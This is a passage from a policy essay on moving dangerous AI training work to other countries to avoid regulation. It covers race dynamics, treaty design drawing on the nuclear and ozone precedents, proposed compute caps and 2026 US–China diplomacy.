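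| Activity | What it needs | How easily it moves |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier training run | Thousands of chips that work together, and a large power supply | With difficulty, and the chips' country of origin may object |
| Training a small specialised model | Perhaps a few hundred rented chips | Easily |
| Running or altering published weights | Anything from one computer to a small cluster | Very easily |
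| Changing where a company is registered | Lawyers and a new address | Easily on paper, though staff and chips may stay |

Engineers also help keep frontier work in a country, but they can move. A Shanghai investor quoted by the Hindustan Times worries that China's best engineers could leave if they can't get enough computing power at home. A state with both engineers and chips is therefore better able to keep frontier work. The United States has both, so it can regulate frontier training more strictly than a country with neither before the work moves abroad. By contrast, no single country can do much to stop people from altering a published model, and trying to do so would probably push much of that activity abroad.

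### If others would do it anyway

Even if the work would otherwise move abroad, that alone does not make it permissible for a state to host it. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who objects to chemical and biological weapons. A colleague offers to find him a job in a laboratory that researches them. If George refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and push the research faster. If only the results mattered, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked the importance of George doing the work himself, against what he cares about most.

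Officials decide on behalf of people who may die, so avoiding personal involvement in harm should count for less for them than it does for George. If a dangerous run will certainly go ahead, and a state can supervise it much better than the alternative host, the state may have good reason to host it.

That is a reason to host the run under strict supervision. It does not justify lowering standards to match rivals', because the run is then as dangerous as it would have been elsewhere, and the state has gained only revenue. Safety justifies at most a rule slightly looser than the state would like, and only if the stricter rule would drive the work somewhere less safe.

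The claim that "others would do it" also usually means only that others might. In the earlier example, each of ten possible hosts had an 80% chance of refusing a dangerous run. If one of them accepts, the run is certain to happen. If that state refuses, there is still an 87% chance that at least one of the other nine accepts. Its refusal therefore lowers the probability of the run by 13 percentage points, even though another state would probably have hosted it. If the run carried 1,000 expected deaths, refusing would save about 130 lives on average, provided the other hosts were no worse.

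The excuse can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose each of the ten governments would refuse to host such runs if it expected the others to refuse, but hosts them because it expects somebody else to accept. Each government's prediction is then correct, and they end up with an outcome none of them wanted. In that situation, the fact that others would host the runs is a reason to seek a joint commitment before treating it as permission to go ahead.

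### When rivals race

In AI policy, the other jurisdiction is most often a rival power. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, replies that China could not keep up without American help. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and much of China's comes from American designs. If so, China's pace depends partly on American export policy, and Washington can't treat it as fixed.

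This influence may not last. DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's chips as the main platform for its next generation of models. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but thinks switching to domestic chips could make China's industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper by researchers linked to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), uses a mathematical model to show when rivalry leads states to accept a shared danger. In the model, two states compete to be the first to use a technology that brings a decisive military or political advantage. In each period, a state can either wait and learn more or use the technology. A state that uses it chooses between the most capable version it can build and a weaker version it understands better. The more capable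 version improves the state's chances in the race but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. Knowledge grows partly by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up.

The risk of disaster depends heavily on enmity, the paper's term for how bad each state thinks it would be if the other won. Greater enmity either raises this risk or leaves it unchanged. The risk also depends on how far apart the two states are. A state that is far behind has little to gain from cutting corners on safety, and one that is level with its rival has a decent chance of winning without doing so. The most dangerous state is a capable one slightly behind a rival it hates, because cutting corners may be its only realistic way to win.

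A much simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the trailing state would lose 100 units in a disaster, and cutting corners brings a 20% chance of one. The last two columns compare its expected losses from waiting and from cutting corners.

| Position | Chance of winning if it waits | Chance if it cuts corners | A rival's win costs 30 | A rival's win costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
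| Far behind | 0% | 5% | 30 against 42.5: waits | 60 against 65: waits |
| Close behind | 10% | 40% | 27 against 32: waits | 54 against 44: cuts corners |
| Level | 50% | 60% | 15 against 26: waits | 30 against 32: waits |

Offloading makes the gamble more attractive. If half the harm from a disaster fell on people in the country hosting the work, the sending state would lose only 50 units. When close behind, it would then cut corners even if a rival's win meant a loss of just 30, because doing so would reduce its expected loss from 27 to 22. The calculation leaves out third states' losses. The effect is smaller for a global hazard, since moving the site does little to reduce the sending state's own losses.

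The model complicates the case for chip controls. Controls that push a rival far behind may lead it to stop taking dangerous risks, but controls that leave it close behind and more hostile could make a disaster more likely. Stafford and colleagues do not say how many months of delay separate the two situations. They also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because states respond by using more dangerous versions, though past a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the risk.

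These results depend on the assumptions, especially that the winner gains a decisive advantage. If Abiri is right that leads disappear within months, losing the race would matter less and there would be less reason to cut corners. Governments may still race if they believe the advantage is decisive.

### Rules that follow the work

A government can reduce leakage by attaching its rules to something the developer still needs after it moves.

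One way a state can discourage developers from moving abroad to avoid its rules is to make access to its customers conditional on compliance, as the EU's AI Act does wherever the developer is based. This works well for a large market. If complying costs $50 million and the market brings in $2 billion, few companies will give up that market. But the condition doesn't affect a developer with no customers there, and it may come too late if the danger arises during training, before there is anything to sell.

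Governments can also put duties on the companies that supply computing power. Nussbaum predicted in 2023 that states would enlist large technology companies to enforce AI rules, much as they enlisted banks against money laundering. The November 2026 rule similarly makes chip exporters and data centres check who owns their customers. If a data centre can't or won't provide the information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. A safety rule could use the same checks, for example by requiring providers to refuse any run above a compute threshold until the developer shows that a competent regulator has approved it.

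Middlemen are the main weakness. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US criminal investigation over possible export violations, reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips while supplying computing power to Chinese companies. Exemptions also create gaps. The American rule doesn't cover computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. Officials would have to verify that those chips only rank videos and don't train new models. Nussbaum himself warns that the fight against money laundering has had limited success.

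Countries could instead agree on the same minimum standards, so that developers gain little by moving. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage, in which companies exploit differences between countries' laws, and fragmentation, in which conflicting national rules divide the market. Lancieri thinks this may push countries with similar interests to form clubs and harmonise their rules, though national rivalry will make that difficult. Countries that harmonise can also settle on a low standard that all of them accept easily. Leaving each country free to exceed the common minimum avoids part of this problem.

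Rules on customers and cloud providers mainly reduce the share of runs that move abroad, while common standards also make the runs that move less dangerous. In the earlier example, the rule removed 80% of the harm from runs that stayed, and moving abroad doubled a run's original harm, so the rule increased total harm once more than 44% of runs left. If a common minimum standard cut the harm of a run abroad from 2 units to 1.2, the rule would reduce total harm as long as fewer than 80% of runs left.

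## Agreements between states and the countries outside them

Common standards usually require an agreement. Once a state has joined one, moving dangerous work abroad can wrong the other members as well as the people it endangers. Each member gives up the work on the understanding that the others will too. If one pays for the same work in a country that never joined, it breaks its promise to the other members. Even a willing and well-informed host can't release the state from that promise.

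Suppose states A and B could each commission a dangerous training run. A run is worth 6 units to the state that commissions it and causes 4 units of expected harm to every state, including that one. If both go ahead, each gains 6 units and loses 8, so each is 2 units worse off than if neither had. They therefore agree not to commission the runs. A could still gain 2 units by cheating, which would cause B 4 units of expected harm whether the run took place in A or in a third country, C. If the agreement covered only runs on members' own soil, A and B could both move their runs to C, and each would again lose 2 units.

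The philosophers H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls defended a principle of fair play, under which people who benefit from others' restraint in a joint scheme owe the same restraint in return. This principle compares what the members have given up, unlike Hansson's rule for fair risk-taking, which compares what people gain from a system of risks.

A transfer can therefore be unfair even if it is relatively safe. If A found a site in C where the run would cause each state only 1 unit of harm, B could still complain that it had given up a run worth 6 and might have found a safe site too. Even if A argues that the point of the agreement was to reduce danger, it should ask the other members for an exception rather than grant itself one.

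### Countries that never joined

C has no duty to respect the agreement between A and B, so it does not breach it by hosting a run they have banned. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. C may still have a customary duty to prevent harm to other countries.

A treaty binds only its members. They can promise not to fund work in an outside country, supply it or buy its products, and they can offer that country something for joining. An outsider can also accept a treaty's rules without becoming a party. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) suggest a similar arrangement with Taiwan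 for AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that thinks superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks) could well cause human extinction.

Countries outside an agreement matter more the closer they are to the frontier of AI development. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. An outsider could catch up sooner if a member sent it money, chips or model weights, so offloading could lose the time that the agreement was meant to gain.

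### The nuclear and ozone treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, limits exports and promises benefits. Members may supply nuclear material, or equipment designed for making or using it, to a country without nuclear weapons only if the material is under safeguards. Safeguards are the inspections and accounts the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The rule applies whether or not the buyer has joined the treaty. In return for giving up nuclear weapons, members get a right to peaceful nuclear energy and a promise of the fullest possible exchange of technology, both under Article IV.

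The NPT has 191 parties, and nine states now have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. It is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the treaty, because many countries never wanted the bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the treaty and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

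India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied before the treaty existed. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for sales. The treaty's export rule still allowed a country outside the treaty to accept inspections of an imported reactor and make weapons material in another one. In 1992 the suppliers began to require inspections of all a buyer's nuclear facilities. But in 2008 they exempted India, which gained access to civilian nuclear trade without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons. That made it harder to tell other countries that they had to join to get the benefits.

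The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, put more direct pressure on outsiders. Members had to stop importing the main chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also stopped importing products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, from non-parties. A country could avoid these bans without joining if the members found that it was keeping to the same limits.

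Developing countries that joined and used little of the chemicals also got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members set up a fund, paid for by richer countries, to cover the added costs. Every UN member has since joined, and together they have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances.

The Protocol lets one member transfer part of its production allowance to another, but only if their combined output stays within their combined limit. A non-party has no allowance, so production moved there would have no such limit.

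The members of the Montreal Protocol still had to deal with cheating. Scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012 and traced much of the increase to eastern China, although China was a member. The emissions fell after the findings became public. Air sampling cannot detect a secret training run, however. Countries also gave up little by joining the protocol because manufacturers soon had substitutes for most of the chemicals, whereas a state that gives up frontier AI has no comparable substitute.

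### Four proposals for AI

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². A coalition led by the United States and China would monitor the chips. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a shorter treaty with the same cap. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries could import advanced chips only if an International AI Agency certified that they properly supervised their AI industries. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) also proposes that an international body certify countries, but it relies mainly on access to markets.

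| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | Belfield | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' work abroad | No funding, hosting or supplying of prohibited research | No explicit rule | National rules also cover companies with headquarters in the country | Work in an uncertified country can lose access to members' markets |
| Exports to outsiders | Normally no AI chips or chipmaking equipment | No transfer of models above the cap | No advanced chips without certification | Members can withhold chips and other inputs |
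| Access for outsiders | They can rent monitored chips in member countries | Members work to share the benefits of safe AI globally | The agency promotes access and benefit-sharing | They can gain market access through certification |
| Enforcement | Inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Self-reporting, and talks on creating an agency | Audits and loss of chip imports | Loss of certification, then trade limits |

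#### Work by members abroad

Scher and colleagues come closest to an explicit ban on offloading. Their agreement would bar members from funding, procuring, hosting, supervising or otherwise assisting prohibited research. They wrote this clause for work that developers split between countries, such as when a company in one country employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each member involved would be responsible for its own part.

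However, that clause covers research, such as work on more efficient training methods or better AI chips. Another article bans training runs above the cap, but only those that a member conducts itself or that take place within its jurisdiction. If a member paid a foreign company to do such a run in a country outside the agreement, the case would depend on the vaguer first article, under which members agree not to "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). A government could dispute whether a particular run did that.

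Miotti's treaty leaves a wider gap. It requires members to prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above the cap, but doesn't specify whether they must do so outside their own territory. The ban on transfer would stop a member from exporting a finished model above the cap, but not from exporting the chips or money to train one.

A single clause could cover both cases by forbidding members to carry out, fund, supply or host, in any country, work that the agreement forbids on their own territory, and by requiring them to stop companies under their jurisdiction from doing so. If the members wanted to allow transfers to safer sites, they could follow the Montreal Protocol and permit transfers only between members and within a shared limit.

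Belfield's national rules would apply to AI trained in a country or by companies headquartered there. A developer could try to avoid these rules by moving its headquarters, but the new host country would also need certification to import advanced chips.

Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries rather than companies or projects. Members could then ban imports from uncertified countries if AI was used anywhere in the goods' supply chain. This would penalise developers for moving to lax jurisdictions, but customs officers can't tell whether a car part was designed with AI. The Montreal Protocol's members considered a similar ban on goods made with ozone-destroying chemicals but not containing them, and decided in 1993 that it was not feasible. A ban on AI services themselves would be easier to enforce.

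#### Exports and access for outsiders

Export controls on AI chips may work better than those on nuclear goods did. Belfield notes that 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the nuclear-related goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain depend on one to three companies. A few governments could therefore cut off chip supplies to a country outside an agreement, if they all took part.

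But an export ban doesn't remove chips that are already abroad. If the UAE stayed out of an agreement that began after the 100,000 chips planned for the first phase of Stargate UAE were in place, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, at the rate used earlier. AI chips typically last only a few years, so refusing to replace them would slowly reduce the danger. Members would therefore have to persuade countries with large data centres to join at the start.

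Scher and colleagues would also require permission to sell other advanced chips to outsiders, and they define these chips so broadly that the rule would cover the processors in most modern phones. The rule would put strong pressure on outsiders but would affect many people who have nothing to do with AI development.

Under their draft, outsiders could still rent AI chips in member countries, where inspectors would check that nobody used them for a banned run. This is almost the reverse of offloading, because it brings outsiders' work to supervised sites. Scher and colleagues say members could also ban this remote access if necessary. A ban would close one route to misuse but give outsiders more reason to build their own chip industry.

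Miotti proposes that members work towards distributing the benefits of safe AI globally. This is fairer to poor countries than limiting the benefits to members, but a country that can get the benefits without joining has less reason to join. The Montreal Protocol's fund avoided this problem by paying only developing countries that had joined and had costs to meet.

### Objections and replies

Many countries resent the NPT because it lets five states keep their nuclear weapons while the other members promise never to acquire any. The five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but they still have their weapons more than 50 years later. An AI treaty could create a similar division. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China initially make up the executive council. The two countries can amend the treaty without the other members' votes, and American and Chinese inspectors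 must both approve every run above 10²² FLOP in any member country.

Scher and colleagues reply that this reflects where most frontier AI development takes place, and that the council can add members. Their answer on the main duty is better, because the cap on training also applies to the United States and China. But the treaty would let developers keep using models they had already trained. They count between 50 and 100 models above the cap in mid-2025, and the countries whose companies own the best of them would keep that advantage for as long as the treaty lasted.

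A related objection is that the treaty would hold back poorer countries. A member could buy AI chips fairly easily, but it would need American and Chinese consent to buy the equipment to make them. Scher and colleagues defend this restriction on the grounds that a country could otherwise join, build a chip industry and then withdraw. They would also leave specialised AI for medicine, climate modelling and industry largely unrestricted. This would preserve many of the benefits a poor country is likely to want first, but the country would still depend on others for chips.

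Coercion of non-members is a more serious problem. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, or if there were no time for them, members could sabotage an outsider's AI project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The members would agree not to treat such attacks as aggression, but their agreement would not bind the outsider, which could still invoke the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. The Charter preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run, however dangerous, is hardly an armed attack.

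Scher and colleagues answer that states would consider force anyway if they believed their survival was at stake, so it is better to write down the limits. Their draft allows force only as a last resort, forbids annexation and regime change, and requires a public explanation and a later review. They cite precedents such as the American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but concede that precedents show that states can take such measures, not that the measures work. The precedents also don't show that the measures are lawful.

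Offloading makes enforcement by military attack especially unfair. If a rich member state secretly paid for a banned training run in a poor country outside the agreement, an attack would hit the host country's people, while the member's own territory might be untouched. An agreement should therefore penalise the member that sent the work before anyone considers attacking the host, unless a catastrophe is so close that there is no time to do so.

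Critics also doubt that inspectors could catch cheating. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors access to suspected sites within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each member country. However, the executive council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft tries to compensate by having both countries run their own intelligence operations and by offering whistleblowers protection and asylum. Countries outside the agreement have no duty to admit inspectors, which makes them attractive places for a member to hide a banned training run.

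The authors think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as about 10,000 advanced chips, but that clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. Small clusters will also become more dangerous as the computation needed for a given ability falls. The paper cites an estimate that it falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, could then train it in about nine days instead of two years.

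That is why the draft restricts research as well as training. The restriction might slow progress among members, but it doesn't bind researchers elsewhere. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms or training spread over many sites made large concentrations of chips unnecessary. Under Miotti's treaty, members would review the cap at least once a year, which could help with declared runs but not with hidden ones. Until members set up an agency, his treaty relies heavily on governments to report their own hardware.

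Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for their treaty. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding stricter limits later. Belfield similarly expects that building the institutions he proposes could take decades. These timetables are realistic for diplomacy, but AI may advance too quickly for agreements made at that pace.

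### What governments have agreed so far

None of the main AI accords limits the transfer of dangerous work to other countries. The only treaty among them is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its members must ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, but they have considerable freedom over how to apply this to private companies. The convention largely exempts research and development, as well as national security. It encourages members to help non-members follow its principles and join, but has no rule against moving AI work to them.

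The convention is open to countries outside Europe, and eleven of them helped negotiate it. Five were Latin American, and none was from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Malaysia, Indonesia and other countries that attract displaced AI work therefore did not help write it.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary arrangement between President Trump and six American technology companies, not an agreement between states. Its reported terms cover internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but don't limit moving work abroad.

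In the same month, the United States and China agreed to hold what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes the plan as a channel for discussing safety. The announcements covered communication about AI risks and didn't mention work in third countries.

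Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what these would cover or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI risks and keep AI under human control, but it mentions no agreement on either point. Neither government announced anything about moving AI work to third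 countries.

Trump raised the subject on his own at the same press conference, saying he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States. An enforceable ban would stop one form of offloading, but he didn't explain how it would work or what would happen to the American projects in the Gulf. He was also urging American communities to accept data centres and take payment for them, so he seems to have wanted to keep the investment at home rather than to protect foreigners. A ban on construction alone would leave companies free to rent foreign sites or export models.

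The American rule on rented computing power took effect on the day of the Trump-Xi meeting, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule. It restricts AI work in third countries, but the United States imposed it alone, to hold China back. A reciprocal rule would also limit what American developers could do abroad.

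The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If they negotiate guardrails, a clause on third countries would matter to both countries, because companies from each already use data centres abroad.

### How far national rules differ

Without a treaty, the limits on a transferred project depend mostly on the host's own law. Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in 20 "middle powers", which they define as jurisdictions that influence how people use AI but host no frontier developer. The sample includes the European Union, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. The study covered risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents.

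Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, which makes them look fairly similar. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and the rest are in documents such as strategies, guidance and draft bills. Eleven jurisdictions cover all four areas, and only five have more than one provision in each. Outside the EU, none legally requires model developers to have their models tested.

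Most of the rules would also apply too late to prevent an accident during training. The prohibitions target what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Almost none of the bodies that test AI have the power to act on the results. An official who found a dangerous ability in a new model might have to ask another agency to intervene, or wait until somebody misused it.

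These figures come from a working paper with data up to 30 July 2026, and they count provisions without measuring how well governments enforce them. A country with one strict law could be safer than a country with ten weak ones. Some governments are also moving quickly, including Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample.

The survey suggests that a certification system would be hard to start. If certification required a binding duty to test frontier models, only the EU among the 20 surveyed would qualify. The members could set a lower standard so that more countries could join, but then a certificate would be weak evidence that a site was safe. They could instead keep the standard high and give other countries several years and some money to meet it.

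Strict rules in one large market might spread without a treaty, but researchers disagree about how far. Schwab and colleagues describe the argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere while giving full safety documentation to European customers and very little to others. On the opposing view, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so making a less safe version for other countries would be too expensive. Even if that is right, other countries benefit only from models that developers also sell in Europe.
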